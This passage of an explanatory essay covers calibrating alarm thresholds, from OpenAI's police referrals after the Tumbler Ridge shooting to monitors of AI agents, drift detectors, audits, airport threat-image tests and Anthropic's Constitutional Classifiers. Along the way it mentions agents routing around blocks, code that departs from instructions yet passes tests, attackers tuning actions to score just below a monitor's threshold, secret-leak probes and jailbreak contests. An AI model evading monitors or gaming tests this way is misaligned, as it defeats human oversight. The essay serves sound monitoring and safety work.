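| **Banned after review** | 80 | 60,000 | 1 in 750 |
| **Referred under a strict rule** | 20 | 180 | 1 in 10 |
| **Referred under a looser rule** | 60 | 12,000 | 1 in 200 |

In this example, better detection would achieve little. If the software flagged all 120 dangerous users and the later steps kept the same proportions, OpenAI would refer 24 of them under the strict rule instead of 20. Most of the dangerous users who go unreported are missed at the last step, where OpenAI has already found and banned 80 but reports only 20. OpenAI also banned the first Tumbler Ridge account without reporting it, so a more sensitive classifier would have made no difference.

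The looser rule refers 40 more dangerous users and 11,820 more harmless ones, or about 300 harmless people for each additional dangerous one. By the rule for setting thresholds, it is worthwhile if a missed referral is more than 300 times as bad as a wrong one. Many people would accept 300 frightening visits to prevent a mass shooting, but that figure assumes the police stop every attacker referred to them. If they would stop one in four, the looser rule adds about 1,200 wrong referrals for each additional attack prevented.

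That share would probably fall as referrals increased. With only one real case in every 200 referrals, police would be in much the same position as the staff reading Monitor A's alerts. Suppose police stop a quarter of the attackers referred to them when referrals are rare, but only one in twenty when they have 12,000 to check. If every real case would otherwise lead to an attack, the strict rule prevents five attacks and the looser one prevents three.

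### How many people OpenAI reports

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Even if every one was a mistake, that is about one in 6 million of the assumed 1.2 billion users. A false referral rate of one in 100,000 would mean reporting 12,000 harmless people, about sixty times as many referrals as OpenAI now makes. OpenAI could therefore lower its threshold for referral considerably before it reached that rate.

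The count doesn't show how many dangerous users OpenAI missed. The 200 could include nearly all dangerous users or almost none. Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't said how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. The company plans to publish a safety report in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including these figures.

OpenAI reports far more people for suspected child exploitation than for possible violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases in the first half of 2026. The two kinds of report call for different judgements. Possessing an abusive image is generally a crime in itself, so the reviewer can often see the offence, whereas a violent conversation is only weak evidence of what the user may do later.

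TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* cites Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, who says current technology can't reliably distinguish a novelist working out a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. He thinks a company can identify a credible threat only from patterns over several sessions. Looking for those patterns would improve precision, but the company would have to examine more of each user's private conversations, including those of people who turn out to be harmless.

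### The harm from a wrong referral

OpenAI first defended its decision publicly by citing the harm that police referrals can do to users. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that the company avoids over-enforcement because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns. A visit can also be dangerous, particularly if officers expect an armed attacker and find a frightened person in a mental health crisis.

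In a Brazilian case, OpenAI sent the FBI messages in which a 36-year-old farmer appeared to plan to kill his eight-year-old son. The FBI passed them to the Brazilian authorities, and police arrested the farmer on June 19 and held him for 54 days. According to Yeniçağ's *Oğlunun canına kıyacaktı*, which relays the BBC's reporting, police found a knotted rope and four bottles of unidentified substances, and said their findings matched the information from OpenAI. The man denies that he meant to harm his son. At the time of that report, prosecutors hadn't charged him, and the investigation was still open.

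OpenAI cites this arrest as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. The arrest may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a man in custody for almost two months over meaningless conversations with a chatbot. Until the investigation ends, nobody can tell whether the referral was correct. The police also received only the man's side of the conversation. A Brazilian defence lawyer argued that investigators need ChatGPT's replies too, to see whether the chatbot was responding to him or steering him. OpenAI could reduce the harm from mistaken referrals by sending the whole exchange.

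Some of the harm falls on people OpenAI never refers. TechCentral.ie describes a concern that people will stop using chatbots for mental health support if they think the company may pass their thoughts to the authorities. If one in 10,000 of the assumed 1.2 billion users stopped for this reason, that would be 120,000 people, ten times the number wrongly referred under the looser rule. Some of them might find better help elsewhere, and others might get none. The concern is plausible, but it is an expert prediction, not a measurement. The same is true of a warning from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, that biased training data could lead monitors to flag members of minority groups disproportionately.

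### The dispute over a duty to report

Victims' families had sued OpenAI in California by July 2026 (Digital Journal, *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*, 2026). British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21, accusing the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting. The province wants compensation and changes to ChatGPT's safeguards. *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tom's Hardware) reports 37 other US lawsuits over the attack.

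The province rejects OpenAI's appeal to privacy. It points out that the company already had the shooter's name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. This is a good answer to any claim that OpenAI wasn't free to call the police, but it doesn't address the broader worry about what would happen if OpenAI called them much more often.

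In March, David Eby, then the province's premier, called for a law requiring AI companies to report dangerous cases. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer quoted by The Straits Times, warned against making the companies "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". The law is currently unclear. Therapists in the United States may have to warn a patient's potential victims, but Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, told TechCentral.ie that a chatbot doesn't have the same "special relationship" with a user.

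The effect of a legal duty to report would depend on how it treated each kind of error. If a company could be penalised for a miss but not for a wrong referral, it would have good reason to report almost everyone it bans, which in the example would mean reporting 60,000 harmless people. Without a duty, the company has an incentive to report too few people, because a miss mostly harms the victims, while referrals may drive customers away. A law could require companies to refer users above a stated level of risk and to publish how many referrals turn out to be mistaken. Another proposal is an independent body that would assess threats before they reach the police. This would address Sharma's objection that AI companies, unlike therapists, lack the training and professional accountability to make such judgements.

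OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, and the company has relaxed its criteria for doing so. Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, says OpenAI still refuses to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI did give the logs to the federal police, but the public can't judge whether the June 2025 chats met the reporting threshold. The lawsuit may eventually make them public if it continues, but the government that filed it has since lost an election. On November 19, Sharma was urging the incoming premier to continue it.

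### How the referral rule changed

The attack came eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been correct that it wasn't imminent in June 2025. But requiring imminence works badly alongside a ban. Once OpenAI closes an account, it expects to see no more of that user's conversations. If the threat is credible but distant at that point, OpenAI won't see it become imminent or report it. The rule made sense only if a ban also removed the danger, but a person planning violence can carry on without ChatGPT or, as in this case, open another account.

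In her letter of February 26, O'Leary writes that OpenAI had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement several months earlier. The company's criteria now account for users who may pose an imminent risk even if they don't discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, she writes, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The published threshold is still "imminent and credible", so the main change is how much evidence OpenAI needs to consider a case imminent.

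O'Leary doesn't say when the new criteria took effect. If they took effect before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, including the shooter's, which it says it would have referred to police under those criteria. Any company that loosens a referral rule should recheck its recent bans, because the people it decided not to report under the old rule may still be dangerous.

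OpenAI has also added responses short of calling the police. In October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations with users who appear fixated on violence, and that OpenAI might pause accounts after several such conversations. It plans to notify parents when it pauses a teenager's account, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. Using these measures by mistake does less harm than wrongly referring someone to the police, so OpenAI can act on weaker evidence. But a user with a second account can keep using ChatGPT during a pause, and a parent can help only if the warning arrives in time. CNA cites a finding by Common Sense Media, a non-profit, that ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all when teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

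### Whether one terrible miss justifies a lower threshold

The shooting shows how much harm a missed threat can do, but OpenAI already knew how harmful mass shootings are. To set the threshold, it also needs the probability that an account like this one leads to violence, which it can't estimate from a single case.

Suppose OpenAI had banned 20 users with similar conversations and one became a killer. The risk from each such user would be about 5%, and the company should obviously report them. If it had banned 20,000 and one became a killer, the risk would be about 0.005%. Someone who considers missing a killer 1,000 times as bad as wrongly reporting a harmless user should report anyone whose risk is above about 0.1%, which means everyone in the first group and no one in the second. The attack would be equally horrifying in both cases. Journalists and courts have examined the one account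 that preceded a massacre, but have had no reason to look at similar accounts whose users never attacked anyone.

OpenAI could count those accounts, but its estimate of the risk would still be rough. If one of 1,000 similar users carried out an attack, the true risk could be anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. OpenAI may also be unaware of other violence by people it banned, which would make the risk higher than its records suggest. British Columbia's complaint says that OpenAI already knew of two attackers in the United States who had used ChatGPT in a similar way. Those cases make it harder to dismiss Tumbler Ridge as a freak event, but estimating the risk from them would also require knowing the total number of similar users.

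Some criticisms of OpenAI don't depend on how the case ended. If the reviewers who read the conversations did recommend a referral, the company should explain why its leaders overruled them. The conflict between banning users and waiting for an imminent threat before reporting them was a flaw from the start, as was the failure to recognise a banned user. OpenAI can fix these faults without knowing how many similar accounts were harmless.

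The case for referring thousands more people is weaker without that number. OpenAI could get much of the evidence by having reviewers apply both the old and new criteria to a random sample of accounts it banned for violent content, without telling them what happened afterwards. This would show how many more people OpenAI would refer under the new criteria. To learn how many of them were dangerous, the company would need the police to report what they found when they followed up its referrals.

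## Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Developers who monitor a model's output can often measure errors more easily than a company that reports users to the police. They can collect examples known to be harmful or harmless and use them to choose a threshold that guarantees a limit on one of the two error rates. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* describes a simple way to do this for monitors that read a model's output as it appears and can stop it partway.

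### From scores to an alarm

After each step, a second model scores the output by estimating the probability that it is safe so far. A step may be a fragment of a word, a line of reasoning or a reply in a conversation. The researchers scored maths solutions with a model trained to grade each step, and conversations with Llama Guard, a classifier that detects harmful content. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold.

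The arithmetic is the same if high scores are the suspicious ones, as with most monitors. A sequence (one whole answer or conversation) then sets off the alarm if its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the developer needs only that score from each sequence to calibrate the monitor.

### Calibrating on 999 harmless sequences

Suppose a developer has 999 harmless sequences and wants false alarms on at most 1% of future harmless sequences. The developer runs the monitor on all 999, sorts each sequence's highest score from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the 990th score, which leaves nine sequences above it.

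If the next harmless sequence comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It sets off the alarm only if it takes one of the top ten places, and the chance of that is 1%. In general, the developer picks the lowest threshold for which

(harmless examples flagged + 1) / (harmless examples + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

This method, called conformal risk control, requires no assumption about how good the scores are. A monitor that gave every sequence a random score would also meet the 1% limit, but it would catch only 1% of the harmful sequences.

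The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With any particular set of 999, the actual false positive rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.6%, and there is a 46% chance that it is above 1%. A stricter version of the method keeps the rate within the limit for, say, 95% of calibration sets. This version allows four flagged examples instead of nine by an exact binomial calculation (the paper uses a slightly more cautious formula). The threshold must therefore be higher, so the monitor misses more.

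A guaranteed rate can still produce too many alerts. In the invented company with 1,000,000 actions a day, a 1% limit on each action allows about 10,000 false alarms, as with Monitor A. To keep them to about 500, the company would need a limit of 0.05% and at least 1,999 harmless examples to certify it. Collecting that many should be feasible, because nearly all traffic is harmless.

### Calibrating on 52 harmful ones

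The developer can limit the miss rate instead by applying the same formula to harmful examples, counting misses rather than flags, and picking the highest threshold that keeps the result within the limit. Harmful examples are much scarcer, however. Anthropic's test of auto mode used 52 real overeager actions. With that many examples, even a threshold that catches every one gives (0 + 1) / (52 + 1), or 1.9%, so the method can't certify a lower miss rate, however good the monitor is.

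| Limit on the miss rate | Fewest harmful examples needed | Misses allowed among 52 |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 9 | 4 |
| **5%** | 19 | 1 |
| **2%** | 49 | 0 |
| **1%** | 99 | Cannot certify |
| **0.1%** | 999 | Cannot certify |

These limits are also averages. A developer who caught all 52 could claim with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 5.6%.

To catch all 52, the monitor needs a threshold low enough to flag the lowest-scoring one. If 40% of harmless sequences score higher than that example, the monitor will also flag 40% of harmless traffic. The developer can guarantee a limit on either misses or false alarms, but the other error rate then depends on how well the scores separate harmful sequences from harmless ones.

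A developer who needs limits on both false alarms and missed harmful cases can calibrate twice. The harmless examples give the lowest acceptable threshold, and the harmful ones give the highest. If the lowest is above the highest, no threshold meets both limits and the monitor itself has to improve.

### What the experiments found

The researchers first tried the method on maths problems, treating a wrong solution as unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits for both models, and also in two tests with harmful conversations. A more complicated monitor that weighs the whole history of scores raised too many false alarms on Mistral's solutions when the limit was 5% or 10%.

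The share of unsafe output caught varied much more. With a false alarm limit of about 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions using the step grader, and about half using Mistral's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation. With a scorer trained on similar data, the monitor caught close to 100% of one set of harmful outputs. With Llama Guard, detection stayed below 80% on conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming, where people deliberately tried to provoke harmful replies.

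A 30% limit would be unusable for most agent work. The maths results are more encouraging about timing, because correct alarms came about halfway through a solution on average, earlier than with the more complicated monitors. Those monitors sometimes caught more wrong solutions, but an alarm prevents less when it comes near the end.

The miss rate also stayed within the set limits, but strict limits led to many false alarms. The false alarm rate was higher for Claude than for Mistral. Claude solves more problems correctly, as the paper notes, but this can't alone explain the difference because the rate counts only correct solutions. Perhaps a stronger model's mistakes look more like correct work. If so, stronger models will need better monitors just to keep both error rates from rising.

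### A hundred chances to be wrong

A guarantee for a single check doesn't carry over to many checks. If each check has an independent false positive rate f, the chance of at least one false alarm in k checks is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If each check has a 1% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% over ten checks, 63% over a hundred and 99% over five hundred. To keep that chance to at most 1% over a hundred checks, the developer can allow a false alarm rate of only 0.01% on each, a method known as the Bonferroni correction. This requires a stricter threshold, so the monitor misses more real problems.

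Calibrating on the highest score in each sequence avoids this problem within a sequence, because the 999 examples already include the effect of repeated checks. But it works only if later sequences are about as long as the ones used for calibration. A threshold calibrated on twenty-step tasks will produce too many false alarms on two-hundred-step tasks.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a probe that reads a model's internal activity before each output and estimates whether that output will leak a secret. In the experiment, one AI agent holds a secret, such as a password-like token, and another agent presses it for up to 20 rounds to reveal it. With the threshold set to flag 5% of outputs in ordinary sessions, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking outputs (82%) from Qwen3-32B. It flagged 5.5% of outputs in sessions where the agent never gave in, and 24% of all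 its flags were real leaks.

Those figures are good enough if a flag only sends one output to a reviewer, but much worse if a flag stops the agent. Sessions in which the agent did not leak had a median of 23 scored outputs, so independent errors at a 5% rate would flag 69% of such sessions at least once. The actual figure was 59%, because false alarms tended to cluster in the same sessions. When Raghav raised the threshold until only 2 of these 51 sessions triggered a flag, the number of leaking sessions caught in time fell from 33 of 38 to 10.

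Repeated certification also uses up the error allowance. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) simulated a system that recertified itself 100 times, with a fresh 5% allowance each time, and found a 99% chance of at least one alarm or failed certificate. Designs that divided a single allowance stayed within it.

### When new cases differ from the old ones

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration set. Formally, the calibration cases and future cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. A new agent model, a new kind of task or a change in an attacker's tactics can break this assumption, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

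Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, studied an alarm that accumulates evidence of change in a forecasting system's errors. The alarm is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of ever going off while the data stay exchangeable. It went off in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial exchangeable data, but in all 135 runs on clean real data. Consecutive readings in real data often depend on each other, and this system also adjusted itself in response to the alarm, which changed the later readings.

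A natural remedy is to give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) tested this on forecasting systems that adapt while their own monitors are running, and it did not stop the alarms.

Raghav's probe shows how a change of rules could have a similar effect. In new sessions where the operator allowed the agent to share the secret, the probe still flagged 97% to 100% of disclosures made just after the agent had read it. If a company calibrated the probe on agents forbidden to share the secret and later relaxed the rule, it would get many more false alarms. The probe also needed calibration data that it hadn't seen in training. A session-level threshold set on the probe's training sessions, and meant to flag 5% of harmless sessions, flagged 29% of them in the test.

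Staff would notice failures like these. A broken guarantee on misses is harder to detect, because the only change may be fewer alerts. GPT-6 Astra's shorter reasoning could break the guarantee for a monitor calibrated on earlier models, because Astra's harmful sessions might score lower than theirs. The 52 or so harmful examples are also less likely to be representative than the harmless ones. Many are staged or come from incidents that somebody noticed, and an attacker who can test the monitor will choose an action that scores just below the threshold.

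### Drift detectors that cry wolf

Developers often use drift detectors, programs that compare recent inputs with a reference set and raise an alarm if the two differ too much. An alarm can warn developers that a calibration is out of date, but drift detectors also raise false alarms and miss real changes.

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a paper for a workshop at the ICLR machine learning conference, Singh (2026) tested five detectors on census records. Each simulated day's batch came from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm was false. The table shows the average number of days with an alarm, out of 30, for three of the detectors. The population stability index (PSI) sorts each feature's values into ranges and compares the share in each range between the batch and the reference set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test also compares one feature at a time, while maximum mean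 discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together.

| Records per day | PSI | KS test | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50** | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **100** | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| **150** | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **200** | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| **300** | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

PSI did badly on small batches because its alarm threshold, the industry's usual 0.2, isn't adjusted for batch size. With 50 records split into ten ranges, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18 for a single feature. With 200 records, the average falls to about 0.05. A team that monitors a rarely used agent with the standard threshold could therefore get a false alarm every day.

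MMD detected almost no drift when Singh shifted the ages in the data by 5 to 20 years, although it looks excellent in the table. The KS test detected the drift on up to 90% of days, depending on the size of the shift.

Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction cut false alarms substantially, but the detailed results list the same counts with and without it. The KS counts are suspiciously low for an uncorrected test. Fourteen independent tests a day at a 5% threshold would raise a false alarm on about 15 days in 30, but the reported count is less than one. The software may have applied a correction in both versions, so we can't tell from this experiment what the correction achieves.

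*What Changed?* (2026) shows that requiring no false alarms can make a drift detector miss real changes. The paper tried to tune several detectors to raise no alarms on unchanging data, then tested them on data that did change. Two raised false alarms at every setting tried. A third, Page–Hinkley, reached zero only at a threshold that missed every drift in one standard test set, and a fourth missed 60% of them.

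### A monitor whose clock doesn't fit the agent

A threshold can also fail because the agent works faster or slower than the monitor's designer expected. Some monitors keep a running score that rises with each worrying event and fades over time. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, studied one that models a coding agent's "frustration" on a scale up to 1, based on signs such as errors. Any rise above the resting level of 0.1 fades by half every 150 seconds. The monitor raises an alert at every action while the score is 0.7 or more.

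Modgil replayed 20 recorded debugging sessions and changed only the time between actions:

| Seconds between actions | Share of the rise that fades in each gap | Sessions that reached 0.7 | Median alerts per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.5% | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| **5** | 2% | 19 of 20 | 16 |
| **15** | 7% | 14 of 20 | 4 |
| **30** | 13% | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| **60** | 24% | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| **150** | 50% | 0 of 20 | 0 |

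The agent took the same actions in every row. If an average action adds 0.025 to the score, at one action a second almost nothing fades between actions, so the score climbs to its maximum and stays there. At one action a minute, the score settles near 0.2, well below the threshold. The same monitor can therefore overwhelm staff with alerts when an agent runs freely and raise none when the agent waits for human approval between steps.

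In five timed sessions with a small model, the median gap was 1.5 seconds, well within the range that produces near-constant alarms. Modgil first presented this as typical of coding agents but later withdrew that claim. A production agent with more capable models worked more slowly, and in its shorter sessions the score never reached the maximum.

One remedy is to make the score fade with each action instead of each second. Modgil tested CUSUM, a standard method that does this, and its alerts were identical at every speed. But it raised 26 alerts in sessions of 25 to 59 actions, so at the chosen threshold it was still close to a constant alarm. A better remedy was to raise an alert when the score first reached 0.7, and not again until it had fallen below 0.5 and returned to 0.7. This produced zero to three alerts per session.

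A monitor that raises fewer alerts doesn't necessarily raise them at the right moments. In the one session where people had marked when they would have intervened, the monitors that responded to changes in the score matched 2 of the 9 marked moments, and Modgil attributed both matches to chance. It is also unclear which moments are right, since in Modgil's earlier work three trained annotators agreed on when to intervene only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

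### How well current models tell good decisions from bad

A calibrated threshold can't make up for a monitor's poor judgement, and recent models still make many mistakes when reviewing coding agents' work. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether an agent's work contained a decision that the user ought to check. In the first task, the models had to spot code that did something important that the instructions hadn't specified. In the second, they had to spot code that departed from the instructions but still passed its tests. The third used real sessions, some of which contained a decision that the user later objected to. Each task had 50 cases that warranted an alert and 50 that didn't.

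The table gives the detection rate, followed by the false positive rate, when the monitor saw the evidence arranged by a method that links each action to the relevant instructions and results:

| | Unspecified behaviour | Departure from instructions | Decision the user objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 76%, 22% | 86%, 58% | 94%, 84% |
| **Kimi K3** | 84%, 20% | 88%, 22% | 58%, 30% |
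| **GLM-5.3** | 80%, 16% | 76%, 12% | 54%, 16% |

Luna has the highest detection rate on real sessions, but only because it raises an alert on almost every one. If one session in twenty contained such a decision, about 6% of Luna's alerts would be correct, barely better than picking sessions at random. About 15% of GLM-5.3's alerts would be correct, but it would miss nearly half of the decisions.

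Arranging the evidence raised the detection rate in all nine comparisons with the raw records and lowered the false positive rate in eight. GLM-5.3's false alarms on real sessions fell from 36% to 16% while its detection rate rose from 46% to 54%. Moving a threshold can't improve both rates at once, so better evidence may help more than finer calibration. These monitors answer only yes or no, so they have no threshold to adjust. Even if they gave scores, 50 harmless cases would be too few to guarantee a false positive rate below 2%.

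### Requiring two detectors to agree

Another way to reduce false alarms is to act only when two detectors flag the same output. Suppose each catches 80% of leaks and flags 5% of harmless outputs. If their errors were independent, both would flag 64% of leaks and 0.25% of harmless outputs. Raising the threshold of a single detector also reduces false alarms, so the pair is better only if it catches more leaks than the single detector at the same false alarm rate.

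Raghav found that pairing the probe with a text detector caught slightly fewer leaks than using the probe alone. He tested a commercial text monitor and a simple text classifier trained on the same examples as the probe, and allowed each arrangement to halt at most one in twenty of the sessions where the agent did not leak. The probe alone caught 10 of 38 leaking sessions, while the best pairing caught 9. With a limit of one in ten, the probe alone caught 17 and the best pairing 15. The text detectors missed most leaks at such strict thresholds, so requiring them to agree with the probe discarded leaks that the probe had caught.

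Differences of one or two sessions could easily be chance, so the result doesn't prove that agreement makes things worse. But Raghav chose the thresholds on the test sessions. This should have favoured the pairs, which had more settings to tune, yet he still found no gain.

A second check can work better when it adds something the first one lacks, as the careful reasoning in auto mode's second stage does. Raghav suggests two thresholds on the probe. A low one would send an output to a reviewer with different information, such as a person or a program that checks the drafted reply before it goes out. A much higher one would halt the agent.

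## Correcting a monitor step by step

Developers calibrate a monitor on the cases they already have. In use, the monitor will get some new kinds of cases wrong, and developers can correct only the errors they find. False alarms are fairly easy to find because each one reaches a reviewer or disrupts a user's work. Misses usually leave no trace, so finding them takes most of the effort.

### Where errors come to light

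Reviewers who read alerts learn how many are false, and often why, but they don't learn about misses because they see only what the monitor flagged.

Appeals reveal false alarms that reviewers missed, such as an account that OpenAI banned by mistake. But many people who are wrongly blocked never appeal, and some appeals come from people who were rightly blocked. Agents are even less likely to complain, because after a block they usually look for another way to finish the task.

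Users and employees sometimes report harm that the monitor missed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. These incidents may not have involved harmful behaviour by a model, but a company that relied only on its monitors would have learned of more than a third of them late or not at all. People mostly report what they can see, so finding hidden misbehaviour requires a deliberate search.

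Airports check for missed threats in two ways. The UK's retained version of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) says newer walk-through metal detectors must be able to select a set percentage of the people who did not trigger the alarm, which is a random audit of unflagged cases. The regulation also covers systems that insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags to test whether staff notice them.

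### Why random audits find so few misses

If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a random audit of 10,000 actions finds one on average and has a 37% chance of finding none.

An audit of unflagged actions finds even fewer harmful ones, because the monitor has already removed some of them. In the invented company, Monitor B passes 999,540 actions a day, of which 40 are harmful. A random sample of 10,000 passed actions contains 0.4 harmful ones on average, so the auditors would find none about two times in three. To find ten misses, they would have to read about 250,000 actions, which at 30 seconds each is roughly a year of full-time work. Even then, the true number of misses could be half the estimate or almost twice as high.

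An audit that finds no harmful actions offers little reassurance. By the rule of three, 10,000 harmless results rule out a miss rate above about 300 a day, but this company has only 100 harmful actions a day in total, so the monitor could be missing all of them. Random audits work much better for common faults. If agents break a minor rule in one out of ten unflagged actions, an audit of 100 will find about ten cases.

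### Sampling near the threshold

If the monitor gives scores, auditors can find more misses by reading mostly cases that scored just below the threshold. Suppose again that Monitor B is Monitor A with its threshold raised. The actions that A would flag and B passes then lie just below B's threshold. There are 9,629 of them a day, including 30 of B's 40 misses. The table shows what happens if the staff audit 1,000 unflagged actions and take 900 of them from this group:

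| | Actions passed by B | Misses among them | Actions audited | Misses found, on average | Actions that each audited one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Just below the threshold** | 9,629 | 30 | 900 | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| **All lower scores** | 989,911 | 10 | 100 | 0.001 | 9,899 |

A purely random audit of 1,000 would find 0.04 misses on average, about a seventieth as many. But the auditors can't conclude that 2.8 in every 1,000 unflagged actions are harmful, because they looked where harm was likely. They have to multiply each miss by the number of actions it represents, which gives an estimate of about 30 misses a day.

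The true figure is 40. The other ten have low scores, and auditing 100 of nearly a million actions will almost never find one. If the auditors found one, it would add 9,899 misses to the estimate. The weighted estimates are correct on average over many audits, but a single audit will usually give a figure that is too low and very occasionally one that is far too high. Sampling near the threshold therefore finds cases that the monitor nearly caught, but not the kinds of harm that it can't recognise.

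In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) used the same kind of correction. Airport staff miss only about 10% of planted images, so to study these misses, the researchers raised their share to 25% of a sample of 600. They then adjusted the results, which amounts to counting each missed image as 0.4 of an image and each detected one as 1.2.

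### Planted threats at airports

Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the airport screener suspects a threat, they press a button, and the system tells them whether it was planted. The airport knows about every planted threat, so it can calculate the screener's detection rate without searching for misses.

Under the regulation, the system must give no sign that a planted image is coming and must store each screener's responses for at least 12 months. Only authorised people may change its settings. The government must check that the images are realistic and the library is up to date.

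Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The system had planted a threat in 2.9% of bags. The researchers measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them and not luck. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. A standard formula, which fitted the data, predicts the reliability of a test k times as long:

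new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the present reliability. By this formula, an airport would need about 170 images per screener to reach 0.8 and 390 to reach 0.9, the range that the paper recommends when a score has consequences for someone's job.

These numbers hold only if the images are hard enough for screeners to miss more than 10% of them on average. When almost everyone scores close to 100%, the scores don't separate good screeners from poor ones. OpenAI's sabotage test had a similar limitation, since a monitor with a perfect score can't show improvement.

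A score on planted images is useful only if it reflects how well screeners find real weapons. Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the planted images were also more likely to catch the real items. There was a modest correlation in one earlier set of data and none in another.

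The planted images are often unconvincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate them, and 34% of the images showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. Screeners who learn to recognise fakes will score better than they would against real weapons.

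AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A staged attack may contain file names or wording that reveal it is staged, and a monitor built on a language model might respond to those instead of the harmful action. Before relying on staged cases, a developer could ask people, or another model, to tell them apart from real ones. If they can, the staged cases need to be more realistic.

Planted cases can also improve performance, because they make targets less rare and give staff regular feedback. If the staff reading Monitor B's 460 daily alerts also received 14 planted ones each day, they would have about 100 results within a week and stay within their limit of 500 reviews. The company would have to leave the planted alerts out of its precision figures.

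An alert planted in the review queue tests only the reviewers. To test the whole system, a developer can have an agent attempt a harmful action in an isolated copy of its usual workspace. If the "less ideal" company from the first section staged 100 such actions, it would see roughly this:

| Stage | Actions remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| **Staged** | 100 | |
| **Examined by the monitor** | 80 | 20 |
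| **Flagged** | 48 | 32 |
| **Opened by a reviewer** | 48 | 0 |
| **Recognised as harmful** | 38 | 10 |
| **Stopped in time** | 27 | 11 |

The biggest loss is at the flagging stage, so the company should try to improve the monitor before it hires more reviewers. Neither a random audit nor a count of alerts would have shown where the biggest loss is.

### How Anthropic corrected its Constitutional Classifiers

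Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check conversations with its Claude models and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer most harmful questions in a subject.

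In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a prototype that was very hard to break but close to unusable. The 183 active participants in a contest spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

To reduce the false alarms, the researchers greatly expanded the list of permitted content, trained on more varied examples and recalibrated the thresholds. They tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers, one for users' messages and one for Claude's answers. They kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. For example, refusals on longer conversations from a public dataset could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. They also switched to a smaller model, which required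 less computation.

| | Refusals on Claude.ai | Protection | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prototype** | About 44% | No universal jailbreak in the contest | High, figure not given |
| **Improved method, same subjects** | About 1.74% | Stopped more of a sample of the contest's attacks than the prototype did | Lower, figure not given |
| **Improved method, chemical weapons only** | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 4.4% of synthetic jailbreaks succeeded, against 86% without classifiers | 23.7% |

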